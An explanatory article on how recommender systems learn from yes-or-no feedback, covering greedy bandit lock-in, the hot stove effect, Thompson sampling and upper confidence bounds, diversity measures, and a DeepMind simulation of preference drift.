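# Learning Preferences from Yes-or-No Feedback, and How It Can Narrow What People Are Shown

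## How a system learns tastes from yes and no answers

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a person, such as songs, films, short videos or news stories. It bases the choice largely on that person's earlier behaviour, much of which amounts to a yes or a no. For example, a listener plays a song or skips it, and a viewer presses thumbs up or thumbs down. An answer that can only be accept or reject is called binary feedback.

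In 2019, one of the engineers behind Spotify's music recommendations was dissatisfied with Discover Weekly, Spotify's weekly playlist of personal suggestions. The engineer fell asleep to ambient music and spent the day listening to electronic dance music, funk and West African tracks, but the playlist filled up with sleepy piano and synthesiser pieces and rarely included the daytime music. According to Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023), this happened because sleep music made up more than 30% of the engineer's listening history and the software treated every stream as a sign of taste.

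A music service builds a playlist by repeating four steps for as long as someone uses the service. The software shows an item, the listener accepts or rejects it, the software updates its estimate of what the listener likes, and it uses the new estimate to choose the next item. This cycle is a feedback loop because recommendations affect the listener's answers, which then affect the next recommendations.

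A person's acceptance rate for a kind of item is the share of times they would accept it if the service showed it repeatedly. The service cannot observe this rate, so it has to estimate it from the answers so far. The simplest estimate is the fraction of offers the person has accepted. If the service has offered the engineer ten ambient tracks and two funk tracks, and the engineer played eight of the ambient tracks and one of the funk tracks, the estimates are 80% and 50%. The real acceptance rate for funk might be 90%, but two answers are far too few to show it.

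Offering more ambient music is exploitation, which means showing what the service currently estimates the person likes best. Exploration means showing something partly to learn whether the person likes it, such as a third funk track. A greedy rule always shows the option with the highest current estimate, so it never explores on purpose. Because the service then gets no new answers about funk, the estimate for funk can stay at 50% indefinitely, however wrong it is.

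Spotify's software is far more elaborate than this. Spotify said in March 2026 that it uses searches, plays, skips and saves, along with the characteristics of the music and the behaviour of other users. Someone who plays a lot of pop may therefore get similar pop songs they have never heard. This speeds up learning, but if the system misreads a response to one track, it can misjudge the listener's taste in a whole genre.

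### Buttons and behaviour

A person gives explicit feedback by pressing a button. A service infers implicit feedback from behaviour, such as watching a video to the end or skipping it. *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, by Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, contrasts social networks where newcomers start by choosing whom to follow with TikTok, which starts from implicit signals such as how long they watch each video.

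Implicit answers are also far more numerous. *Negative Feedback for Music Personalization* (Mei, Bembom and Ehmann, 2024) used data from the internet radio service Pandora, with roughly thirteen skips for every four thumbs up and one thumb down. About a third of the Pandora users never gave a thumbs up but did skip, so a model that learns from skips can personalise music for them too. The imbalance is even greater in short video. *PersonaAct* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded two people browsing 1,719 videos. The viewers liked 6.5% of the videos and commented on or shared 0.3%, while every video yielded a watch time.

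Companies also have a practical reason to keep the explicit answer simple, since people answer an easy question more often. Netflix once had viewers rate films with stars. When it tested thumbs instead, it saw a 200% increase in ratings, according to a company statement quoted in The Streamable's *Confirmed*. But the service gets less information from each answer.

### What a yes or a no leaves out

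The most obvious thing a yes-or-no answer loses is how strongly a person feels. A thumbs up for a film someone quite enjoyed looks the same as a thumbs up for a favourite, so Netflix later added a third button, the double thumbs up. In *Double the Thumbs For Even Better Recommendations*, Netflix says that viewers' feelings go beyond like and dislike, and that the new button allows more specific suggestions.

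A yes-or-no answer also leaves out the reason behind it, which is a serious problem with skips. *The Skipping Behavior of Users of Music Streaming Services* (2019) used Spotify data from August 2018 to confirm an older analysis, which found that listeners skip a quarter of all streamed songs within the first five seconds and hear only about half to the end. People probably don't dislike half of what they play. Some skips come in the closing seconds, where many songs have only silence or a long fade-out, so the listener has heard practically the whole song. Habit also affects when people skip. *Why People Skip Music?* (2023) describes earlier research that sorted listeners into four types by how they skip within a session, and found that the length of the session, the time of day and the type of playlist all influenced the pattern.

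A skip may mean that the listener dislikes the song, has grown bored with it after loving it for many plays, or just doesn't want to hear it at that moment. Mei and colleagues point out that Pandora users sometimes give a song a thumbs up on one station and a thumbs down on another. A person can like both jazz and rock without wanting to hear them in the same hour. A single acceptance rate for the song averages over the two situations, so it doesn't accurately describe either one.

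A yes can be just as misleading. Spotify found that people play music to sleep or exercise, to entertain children or guests, and on shared accounts. Its analysts counted millions of such users, who relied on its recommendations less than others did. The comparison does not prove that bad recommendations were the reason, but it fits the engineer's experience.

A system gets no answer about an item it never showed, so its designers have to decide how to treat that item. A common method is to pick songs at random and count them as rejections during training. Mei and colleagues tested a version of this in which they drew a batch of random songs and counted the one their model scored highest as the rejection. The model's accuracy, measured as how often it ranked a song the user had liked above one the user had rejected, rose with the size of the batch up to about a thousand songs and then fell.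 The researchers think the likely cause is that very large batches contain songs the listener would have enjoyed, so the model learns to lower the ranking of music the listener never rejected. Using real skips and thumbs down as the rejected examples worked better, and accounted for most of the roughly six-point gain in accuracy over a model without negative feedback.

### Pariser's filter bubble

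The fear that media could narrow what a person sees predates this software. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, trace it back to at least the 1950s, citing Joseph Klapper's account of mass communication as an agent of reinforcement and Nicholas Negroponte's imagined newspaper, the "Daily Me". Cass Sunstein popularised "echo chamber" for the internet in 2001, and ten years later the activist Eli Pariser introduced "filter bubble", the term that caught on.

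Pariser, in *The Filter Bubble* (2011), argued that personalisation creates "a unique universe of information for each of us". He thought it was new that each person is alone in the bubble, cannot see it, and never chose to enter it. In his best-known example, he had two friends search Google for "BP" in spring 2010, during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. One got news, including links about the spill, and the other got investment information. Two people and one query are thin evidence, but the example made the idea easy to grasp.

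The book is more useful here for its account of the mechanism, which Pariser calls the "you loop". Someone looks up an old girlfriend on Facebook out of mild curiosity. The site counts the visit as interest and shows more of her posts. He clicks on a few, and the site takes the clicks as confirmation. Matt Cohler, an early Facebook employee, explained the trap to Pariser by describing a blind hiker who looks for the highest peak by always stepping uphill. The hiker may well stop on a foothill, because every step from there leads down, and the greedy rule can get stuck in the same way.

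### Why a feed can be narrow

Sometimes a feed is narrow because the person's taste is narrow. A listener might turn down rock, rap and country dozens of times and play string quartets every evening. If nine in ten recommendations are then quartets, the service has learned the listener's taste correctly, and a more varied feed would be worse.

Pariser's film example shows premature narrowing, in which a system reduces the range of what it shows someone because it has too little evidence, not because the person's taste is settled. Netflix shows him a romantic comedy, he likes it, and it shows him more. He writes that to find out who he really is, the service should keep testing its guess by showing him *Blade Runner*, a science fiction film. Otherwise he keeps getting films with Hugh Grant and Julia Roberts, and the service never learns whether he likes science fiction.

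Alternatively, the taste itself may have changed. Pariser cites an experiment that the political scientist Shanto Iyengar published in 1982. Residents of New Haven watched six days of television news, into which Iyengar had inserted different segments for different groups. Pollution rose from fifth to second in a ranking of six national issues among those who saw stories about it. The experiment involved no recommender, and the importance people give an issue differs from a taste in music, so it only indirectly supports the idea that a feed can change what its audience wants. DeepMind researchers have modelled the full cycle, but only in simulation.

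These cases call for different responses. Exploration would help the film viewer but irritate the lover of quartets. If a person's taste has changed, their yes is now sincere, and whether anything went wrong depends on whether one judges by their old taste or their new one.

The Spotify engineer's case doesn't fit any of them well. The system had plenty of evidence and the engineer's taste had not changed, but the estimate was still wrong because the streams came from music played during sleep. More data of the same kind would have made the estimate worse, since every night added hours of ambient music.

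### One label for different measurements

Researchers studying filter bubbles often measure different things. For *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026) coded 40 of 116 relevant papers in detail. Some of the studies examine what the software recommends. For example, Michiels and colleagues (2023) compared the topics and political variety of recommendations on two news sites. Other studies, such as Anwar and colleagues (2024), measure what people consume. Gausen and colleagues (2022) compared four algorithms by their effects on users' preferences.

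Albert and colleagues suggest that findings in the field conflict partly because studies measure different things. This explanation is convincing, since a service can recommend a narrow range to people who still read widely elsewhere. Researchers who measure recommendations will then report a bubble, while those who measure reading will not. Some of the confusion goes back to Pariser, who used "filter bubble" to refer to the loss of chance discoveries, confirmation bias and the pull of stories about sex and gossip. The review does not show how common each approach is, because Albert and colleagues chose papers to highlight contrasts.

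These places of measurement also don't correspond to the causes of narrowing. We would expect narrow recommendations if the system had learned a person's taste well, if it had stopped searching early, or if the person's taste had shifted.

Stray and colleagues would drop the term "filter bubble" from empirical work. They list definitions that barely overlap. One scholar defines a filter bubble as a network that leaves out relevant voices, another as a group whose members prefer to talk among themselves, and a third as a decline in the variety of one user's recommendations over time. Researchers' measures are just as hard to compare, ranging from the average political slant of YouTube suggestions to the share of time someone spends on news sites with the opposite political leaning.

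They propose instead to study the feedback loop directly by measuring what people engage with, what the service shows them, and what they think. Demonstrating the full loop would require evidence, using the same measures throughout, that engagement changes what people are shown, that what they are shown changes what they think, and that what they think changes what they engage with. They think each link probably exists in some form, often a weak one, but that nobody has shown all three together for a real recommender. The algorithm's designers control only how engagement changes what people are shown.

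This is a sensible programme for political opinion, but it fits entertainment less well, because Stray and colleagues hold that the phenomenon matters only if it changes what people think. A viewer who would have loved *Blade Runner* but never saw it has lost something, even if their opinions haven't changed.

### Measuring range

The simplest measure of range is the number of categories that appear in a stretch of the feed. It ignores proportions, so researchers often add entropy, which depends on how evenly the feed is spread. If p is a category's share of the feed, the formula is

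H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over all categories and a category with no items adds zero. The result is in bits.

For a feed of 50% comedy, 30% music and 20% sport, the three terms are 0.500, 0.521 and 0.464. For one of 90% comedy, 10% music and no sport, they are 0.137, 0.332 and 0.

| Feed | Categories shown | Entropy | Equivalent number of equal categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/30/20 | 3 | 1.49 bits | 2.8 |
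| 90/10/0 | 2 | 0.47 bits | 1.4 |

The last column is 2 raised to the power of the entropy, which many people find easier to read. By this measure, the lopsided feed is about as varied as one with 1.4 equally common categories. The number of categories and the entropy can rank feeds differently. A 98/1/1 feed has more categories than the 90/10/0 feed, three instead of two, but its entropy is lower, at 0.16 bits. Both measures also depend on how finely the categories are divided, and neither reflects that football is more like rugby than opera.

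Entropy also depends on whether it is measured for each user separately (individual diversity) or for everything all users consume together (collective diversity). If one listener hears only jazz and another hears only metal, in equal amounts, each has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible, but their pooled listening has an entropy of one bit.

Zhao and colleagues tracked the number of categories in windows of 50 videos on Bilibili, a Chinese video platform. They trained software agents to imitate the two viewers they had recorded, then ran each agent on a new account. After 800 interactions, the number of categories had fallen by 20% for one agent and 40% for the other, and entropy had fallen similarly. But a new account has no history, so correct learning would also produce some decline.

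*Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) argues that diversity measures in general cannot distinguish a well-modelled preference from confinement. It proposes giving simulated users contrasting behaviour and comparing the resulting feeds. Zhao and colleagues adapted the idea to a single account. Their agent watched 400 videos in character and then 400 with its reactions reversed, so that it hurried past the videos it would have watched longest. They scored the difference between the two feeds from 0 (identical shares of each category) to 1 (no category in common).

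Bilibili's feed changed most, with scores of 0.34 and 0.27 for the two agents. On Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, one agent scored 0.29 and the other only 0.11, which suggests that the second agent's new answers had little effect on the videos it received. However, the experiment had no control run with unchanged behaviour, and two stretches of 400 videos would differ somewhat anyway. The agents also imitated viewers only roughly. For the viewer whose agent scored 0.11, the predicted watch times were off by 19 seconds on average, when the average watch lasted 22 seconds.

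## A learner that always shows its current favourite

The greedy rule can get stuck even with only two options and a listener whose taste never changes. Suppose a music service can play two kinds of music, A and B. The listener would accept A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, but the service has to estimate these rates from the listener's responses. It plays each kind once, then always plays whichever has the higher fraction of acceptances so far, breaking ties with a coin toss.

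Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines nicknamed one-armed bandits. A gambler faces a row of machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. Each pull shows what that machine paid, but not what the others would have paid. Similarly, playing B gives the service information about B but none about A.

### Four possible starts

The first two answers can come out in four ways.

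| First answer to A | First answer to B | Chance | What the greedy rule does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 36% | Plays A for good |
| No | Yes | 16% | Plays B for good |
| No | No | 24% | Tosses coins until the first yes, then plays that option for good |
| Yes | Yes | 24% | Depends on the answers that follow |

If the listener rejects A and accepts B, A's score is zero and B's is 100%. B's score will fall towards 40% as rejections come in, but its one acceptance keeps it above zero. A's score can change only if the service plays A, which it never does again because B's score is always higher. This is lock-in, where a learner shows one option for good, whether or not it is the best one. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) describes this sequence as the classic example of how the greedy rule fails.

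If the listener rejects both, the coin tosses continue until the first acceptance. Each toss has a 30% chance of leading to an acceptance of A and a 20% chance of leading to an acceptance of B, so B gets the first acceptance 40% of the time. This outcome accounts for 9.6% of all cases, and adding the earlier 16% gives 25.6%. The service locks onto the worse option at least that often. The cases where the listener accepts both raise the figure further, because A can still have a run of rejections soon afterwards.

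Zhou, Li and Wang (2026) prove in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* that the greedy rule always ends up on a single option, even when several options have the same acceptance rate. A listener who enjoys A and B equally would still end up hearing only one of them. This matters more than the 25.6% for the range of what people hear, because it happens even when the rule has made no mistake about which option is best.

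A longer trial period reduces the risk of lock-in but does not remove it. After five plays of each option, B is ahead about 17% of the time. Many of those leads are temporary, because B's score drifts down towards 40% and the service returns to A once it drops below A's. In about 6% of cases, though, the listener has accepted A at most once in five plays and B more often. B's score would then have to fall to 20% or lower before the service tried A again. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) includes a proof that some chance of permanent lock-in remains after any fixed number of trial plays.

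Lock-in can happen without a recommender system. If shoppers can see everyone's past results and each buys whatever has done best so far, they follow the greedy rule as a group. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes earlier proofs that such a group can get stuck with substantial probability, even after many initial samples or if the shoppers are somewhat optimistic or pessimistic.

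### Why the first answers count most

Early answers matter more partly because each one changes the score more. If the listener accepts A once and then rejects it, A's score drops from 100% to 50%. If the listener has accepted A 60 times in 100 plays, one more rejection lowers the score only to 59.4%. Early answers also affect what the service plays next. In a survey that asked a hundred questions about each option, later answers would outweigh a bad start, but under the greedy rule a bad start can prevent the later questions from being asked.

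Zhou and colleagues make this precise. The listener's answers to successive plays of A and B can be treated as two lists written in advance, one for each option. An option's score rises and falls as the answers on its list are counted in order. Apart from ties, the greedy rule settles on the option whose lowest score is higher.

Suppose A's lowest score is 30% and B's is 35%. If the service kept playing A, A's score would eventually fall to 30%. B's score would then be at least 35%, so the service would switch to B. A's score would stay at 30%, and B's would never fall that far, so the service would never go back. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) contains a related proof that the lower of two averages can never rise under the greedy rule, because the rule only collects answers about the option with the higher average.

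Zhou and colleagues prove their result for a greedy rule that starts every option with some imaginary answers. The result also holds if the listener accepts both options the first time each is played, since each then starts with one acceptance.

The lowest point usually comes early, because an average of a few answers swings widely. After the listener accepts A for the first time, there is a 16% chance that the next two answers are rejections, which would lower A's score to one third. The chance that the score ever falls that low is only 21%, so about three quarters of that chance comes from the next two plays. Once the listener has accepted A 18 times in 30 plays, it would take 24 rejections in a row to bring the score down to one third.

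The 21% comes from a short calculation. Count +1 for each rejection and −2 for each acceptance after the first. A's score is one third or lower whenever the total is 2 or more. Let r be the chance that the total ever climbs by one. A rejection does this at once, while an acceptance leaves three steps to climb, so

r = 0.4 + 0.6r³

The solution below 1 is r ≈ 0.457. The chance of climbing two steps is r², or about 21%.

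Comparing the two options' lowest scores in this way also gives the last row of the table. When the listener accepts both options at first, the learner still locks in B between 10% and 18% of the time. That brings the total chance of ending up with the worse option to between 28% and 30%.

### The hot stove effect

The greedy rule corrects overestimates but can leave underestimates in place. After one acceptance, the service overestimates B at 100%. It keeps playing B, and the new answers bring the estimate down towards 40%. After one rejection, it underestimates A at 0% and stops playing A, so it gets no new answers to correct the estimate.

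Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. The name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and never again sits on any stove lid, hot or cold. Denrell and March argued that apparent caution and resistance to change in people and organisations may come just from repeating what has worked, which creates a bias against options that at first seem worse than they are. This bias is strongest against risky and new options. It shrinks if the learner adapts more slowly or remembers past results less reliably, but such a learner also stays longer with poor options.

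A recommender may show an option less often after a rejection instead of dropping it completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the bias remains in that case. Suppose a listener accepts A 60% of the time, and the service plays A once, then nine more times if the listener accepts it but only once more if the listener rejects it. After an acceptance, the expected share of accepted plays is (1 + 9 × 0.6)/10, or 64%. After a rejection, it is 0.6/2, or 30%. The overall expected estimate is therefore 0.6 × 64% + 0.4 × 30%, or about 50%, which is below the true rate of 60%.

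The averaging is sound, but the learner gets nine more answers after a lucky start and only one after an unlucky start, so an unlucky start has more effect on the final average. Denrell shows that this happens with any distribution of results, as long as a better first impression leads to more trials. In his example, a learner makes ten more trials after a good start and one after a bad start, and 59% of the final averages are below the true value.

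More careful statistics help only partly. A Bayesian learner starts with a range of plausible values and gives small samples less weight. Denrell finds that such learners' estimates are correct on average, but in his model most estimates still end up below the starting average, balanced by a minority well above it. The bias fades as the samples grow, so a service will eventually correct itself if it keeps playing A occasionally, but not if it plays only B.

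### How one rejection spreads to similar items

So far, a rejection of A has affected only A. In a recommender that also uses the characteristics of the music, as Spotify's does, it affects similar tracks too. A simple way to make such predictions is logistic regression. Each feature of an item, such as "jazz" or "vocal", has a weight. The model adds up the weights of the item's features and converts the sum x into a predicted chance of acceptance:

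predicted acceptance = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If all the weights are zero, the prediction for every item is 50%. After each answer, the model adjusts the weight of every feature the item has:

change in weight = step size × (answer − prediction)

Here the answer is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection.

Suppose the step size is 1 and the listener rejects a vocal jazz track. The weights for "jazz" and "vocal" each change by 0 − 0.5, so both become −0.5. An instrumental jazz track has the features "jazz" and "instrumental", whose weights now add up to −0.5. Its predicted acceptance drops from 50% to 38%, although the service has never played the listener any instrumental jazz.

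| Track | At the start | After a no to vocal jazz | After a further yes to instrumental electronic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocal jazz | 50% | 27% | 27% |
| Instrumental jazz | 50% | 38% | 50% |
| Instrumental electronic | 50% | 50% | 73% |

This is useful if the listener dislikes jazz in general, because it spares them dozens of tracks they would have skipped. If they only disliked the singer, a greedy service now plays everything else predicted at 50% before it tries instrumental jazz. Accepting instrumental jazz once at that point would raise its prediction from 38% to 68%, but the listener can't accept it until the service plays it. The last column shows that shared features can also partly reverse this effect. Instrumental jazz returns to 50% after the listener accepts instrumental electronic music, but the greedy rule still doesn't play it because the electronic music has a higher prediction.

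People make the same mistake. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, asked 101 people to collect honey from cartoon bees that varied in four features, such as stripes and wings. Bees with one combination of two features were dangerous, and the rest were friendly. One group learned whether a bee was dangerous only if they approached it, which is half of the feedback problem in a recommender. The other group learned this whether or not they approached it.

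In a later test, people who had learned only from the bees they approached made the right choice 71.5% of the time, against 81.5% for the fully informed group. Those who had learned only from the bees they approached had more often settled on a single feature as the sign of danger, so they avoided friendly bees that had it. The difference in points earned was not statistically significant, partly because a few people in the fully informed group approached nearly every bee and were stung often.

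Rich and Gureckis also ran a computer model of the task. When the model received feedback only on bees it approached, it kept avoiding some friendly ones, but this bias disappeared when it received the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen bees. This suggests that the bias came from which feedback the learner missed rather than how much.

The greedy rule can recover from a wrong favourite when answers about B also reveal enough about A. For example, if the service knew that the two acceptance rates add up to 100%, B's score settling at 40% would show that A's rate is 60%, and the service would switch to A. Slivkins and colleagues prove that the greedy rule is reliable only in problems like this, where learning the true rate of any inferior option is enough to show that it is inferior. Other problems have what they call a decoy, a false picture of the listener's taste in which B is best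 and has exactly the acceptance rate the service observes. More plays of B then only confirm the false picture.

Researchers have found decoys in almost all cases of several standard models, including those in which similar items have similar acceptance rates. This shows only that the chance of getting stuck is above zero, and that chance may be very small. Variety can also help. If the best choice depends on the user or the time of day, a greedy service ends up trying different items even though it always shows its current favourite. In one common type of model, where each feature adds a fixed amount to an item's appeal, enough variety of this kind makes the greedy rule succeed.

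### Giving A another chance

Google and Meta have tested deliberate exploration on live platforms. The main methods are easiest to follow with two options, so this example again uses the worst start, in which the listener has rejected A once and accepted B once.

The simplest method keeps the greedy rule but adds imaginary answers to each option's record. If the listener has accepted an option S times in N plays, its score becomes

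(S + a) / (N + b)

where b is the number of imaginary plays and a is the number of imaginary acceptances among them. With a = b = 2, each option starts as if the listener had already accepted it twice. After the first two answers, A's score is 2/3 and B's is 3/3. The service plays B, but B's score must eventually fall towards 40%, so A is certain to get another play. Two rejections of B in a row are enough, since they lower its score to 3/5.

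The imaginary answers have to be optimistic, or the service could still stop showing A permanently. With a = 1 and b = 2 (one imaginary yes and one imaginary no), A's score after the rejection is 1/3, and B's score might never fall that low.

With a = b = 2, A can still lose its place permanently after several bad answers, but the chance that B locks in drops from nearly 30% to under 9%. With a = b = 10, it is below 0.01%. Zhou and colleagues show that this chance falls exponentially as the number of imaginary answers grows, as long as those answers are optimistic enough.

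Thompson sampling instead makes the choice partly random. For each option, the service keeps a distribution that shows how plausible each possible acceptance rate is. In the version described in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012), all rates from 0 to 100% are equally plausible at first. Each rejection shifts the distribution towards lower rates, and each acceptance towards higher ones. Before each play, the service draws one rate at random from each option's distribution and plays the option with the higher draw.

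After one rejection, the plausibility of a rate x for A is proportional to 1 − x. After one acceptance, the plausibility of a rate y for B is proportional to y. The chance that A's draw is above a given y is (1 − y)², so the chance that it beats B's draw is

∫₀¹ 2y(1 − y)² dy = 1/6

The service therefore has a one in six chance of playing A again. If it plays B next and the listener rejects it, that chance rises to three in ten. If it plays A and the listener rejects it again, the chance drops to one in ten.

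*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives an example in which Thompson sampling chooses three options about 82%, 0% and 18% of the time, respectively. The greedy rule would always choose the first. Thompson sampling sometimes tries the third because it might turn out to be the best, but it almost never tries the second because the evidence already shows that it is worse. A rule that explores completely at random would waste plays on the second option.

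The upper confidence bound method removes the chance element and gives each option credit for being little known. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes the principle as assuming that each option is as good as it can possibly be, given the answers so far. In the version in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), the service plays the option with the highest value of

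average + √(3 ln t / 2N)

where t is the number of the current play and N is how often the service has already played that option. The second term is large for options with few plays. It shrinks as the service plays an option and grows slowly while it plays something else.

On the third play, A's value is 0 + 1.28 and B's is 1 + 1.28, so the service plays B. If the listener keeps accepting B, then by the eighth play A's value has risen to 1.77, while B's has fallen to 1.72 because the service has now played it six times. The service therefore tries A again, even though the listener has never rejected B.

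### What exploration costs

All these methods sometimes play an option with a lower current estimate, and that option often is worse. Researchers measure the loss as regret, which is the expected number of acceptances lost compared with always playing the best option. In the example, each play of B adds 0.2 to the regret, because the listener accepts B 20 percentage points less often than A.

Zhou and colleagues split regret into two parts. One is the cost of lock-in, which for two options is

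number of plays × difference in acceptance rates × chance of locking onto the worse option

The other is exploration, meaning the plays spent on inferior options before the service drops them. In the example, the plain greedy rule loses an average of between 56 and 60 acceptances to lock-in over 1,000 plays. With a = b = 10, that loss practically disappears. But B now starts with ten imaginary acceptances, and its score takes about 20 typical plays to fall to 60%, during which the service loses about 4 acceptances.

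The loss from lock-in keeps growing with the number of plays, while this loss from exploration does not. Exploration is therefore not worthwhile if the horizon, the total number of plays, is short enough. In the example, when a equals b and the service will make six plays or fewer, the formula that Zhou and colleagues use to choose the number of imaginary answers gives zero.

They also compared rules in simulations, using 100 random pairs of options with acceptance rates between 1% and 99%. The figures below are average regret, measured in lost acceptances.

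| Rule | 1,200 plays | 3,200 plays |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 42.5 | 112 |
| Greedy, with a random choice one time in ten | 23.4 | 56.1 |
| Upper confidence bounds | 21.4 | 32.6 |
| Thompson sampling | 6.0 | 7.9 |
| Greedy, with imaginary answers adjusted as it learns | 4.2 | 5.5 |

The greedy rule's regret grows almost in proportion to the number of plays, as expected from lock-in. The regret of the rule with random choices does too, because that rule never stops trying the worse option. The last row is striking because its rule has no separate exploration step. It just starts with higher estimates for every option and lowers them more slowly. However, these results come from simulated listeners with fixed tastes.

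Upper confidence bounds do poorly here despite a strong mathematical guarantee. The guarantee, given in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, is that regret grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of plays. In the example, this limits the loss to about 208 acceptances after 1,000 plays, which is no help because always playing B would lose only 200. After 10,000 plays the limit is about 277, while always playing B would lose 2,000. The guarantee is therefore useful only for a service that keeps learning about the same few options for a long time.

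The greedy rule also does well when there are many options. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*, Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020) found that it beat upper confidence bounds in simulations where the number of options was at least the square root of the number of plays (about 32 options for 1,000 plays). When one option does poorly, the greedy rule moves on to the next, so it explores without being designed to. With hundreds of options, the one whose lowest-ever score is highest is also likely to have a high acceptance rate. The other methods spend many plays checking options that are slightly or much worse.

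Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet (2021), in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the options' rates come from a known distribution. They argue that many practical problems have many options and relatively few rounds, and that upper confidence bounds can take an extremely long time to overtake the greedy rule. A music service choosing from a large catalogue for a new listener, who may leave after a few dozen songs, fits that description well.

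But the argument depends on there being many options close to the best. It applies to a listener who would be happy with any of a hundred pop songs, but much less to someone whose favourite is a rare genre, because a single early skip can remove that genre, leaving nothing in the catalogue that they would like nearly as much.

Regret also doesn't measure variety. If a listener would accept each of fifty genres 60% of the time, a service that plays only one of them has zero regret. Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds counter premature narrowing by making the service far more likely to find A, but once it has, it plays B less and less. Designers who also want the listener to hear some B have to make variety a separate goal.

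## A DeepMind simulation in which tastes shift with exposure

The listener in the last section accepted A 60% of the time, no matter how often the service played it. Real listeners can grow fonder of what they keep hearing, or tire of it. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) modeled this mathematically in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. In their model, the user either clicks or doesn't click on each recommendation, and each response changes what the user will want next.

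The researchers, who worked at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, use "filter bubble" only when a system selects a limited range of content. They use "echo chamber" when repeated exposure raises or lowers a user's interest in something, even if no other people are involved.

### How each answer changes the next one

In the model, a user's interest in an item is a number, μ, that can take any value. The chance of a click is 1 / (1 + exp(−μ)), the same curve as in logistic regression, but here it describes the person and not the software's guess. An interest of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73% and −1 gives 27%. Each time the system shows an item, interest in it moves by a step δ, which differs from item to item:

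μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + δ after a click

μₜ₊₁ = μₜ − δ after no click

Suppose interest is 1 and δ is 0.01. The user clicks 73% of the time, so the average change in interest per showing is 0.73 × 0.01 − 0.27 × 0.01, or about +0.005. At an interest of −1, the average change is about −0.005. A preference in either direction therefore tends to grow. If the system shows the item at every step, an interest of 1 typically reaches about 5 after 500 showings, at which point the user clicks 99% of the time, and about 50 after 5,000.

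Jiang and colleagues call this degeneracy, meaning that interest drifts without limit from where it began. They measure the drift over all items a as

‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = √ Σ (μₜ(a) − μ₀(a))²

Interest is weakly degenerate if this distance exceeds every level at some point, even if it later falls back (lim sup = ∞). It is strongly degenerate if the distance eventually rises above every level and stays above it (lim = ∞). Each definition requires its condition to hold with probability 1.

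They prove that an item shown again and again degenerates weakly under very mild conditions. Roughly, there must be some level of interest above which a further rise is always possible and below which a further fall is always possible. This is enough because, with unlimited time, a long enough run of chance changes in one direction will move even a stable interest past any level. Strong degeneracy also requires that each change in interest be no larger than some maximum, and that, once interest is far enough from zero, the average change be away from zero by at least some fixed amount.

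These proofs follow a single item that the system always shows, so the recommender's choices play no part in them. If a user's interest behaves this way, the system can control only how fast that interest drifts, unless it stops showing the item.

### Reinforcement and boredom

A simpler version of the model, without chance, shows how much depends on the direction of the effect. Each showing multiplies interest by 1 + k and adds a constant b:

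μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b

Exposure reinforces interest when k is positive and causes boredom when k is slightly negative. The table starts from an interest of 1.

| Showings | 10% reinforcement, b = 0 | 10% boredom, b = 0 | 10% boredom, b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| 40 | 45 | 0.01 | 0.51 |

Interest grows exponentially if exposure reinforces it, and settles at −b/k if exposure causes boredom. That limit is 0 in the third column and 0.5 in the last. So if two people start with the same interest and see the same feed, one can become obsessed while the other becomes indifferent.

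The DeepMind simulation contains both effects, but the paper gives this little attention. Jiang and colleagues drew each item's δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01. About half the items therefore have a negative δ, so a click lowers interest and a skip raises it. On average, this moves interest in those items back towards zero, and the user ends up clicking on them about half the time. Interest goes to plus or minus infinity only for items with a positive δ, although the paper, citing the theorem on strong degeneracy, states that this happens for every item.

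The rule also makes acquired tastes very unlikely. An item that starts at −1 will almost certainly fall further if its δ is positive, and will rise only to indifference if its δ is negative.

### Five ways to choose

The simulated user starts with random interests between −1 and 1 in 100 items. At each of 5,000 steps, the system shows five items, and the user clicks on any number of them. Jiang and colleagues compared five selection rules:

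- Random choice.
- The Oracle, which has access to the user's true interests and shows the five highest.
- The Optimal Oracle, which shows the five items with the largest δ.
- Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds, which have to learn from the clicks.

Under every rule except random choice, both the feed and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to five items. Interests drifted fastest under the Optimal Oracle, followed by the Oracle, Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds. They drifted much more slowly under random choice, because it showed each item about once in 20 steps.

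Thompson sampling would end up showing mostly the five best items even if the user's tastes were fixed, so a narrow feed alone is not evidence that tastes have changed. In the simulation, however, the user goes from a mild preference for many items to an extreme preference for a few. By then the system's estimates are right, and more exploration would only turn up items the user no longer wants as much.

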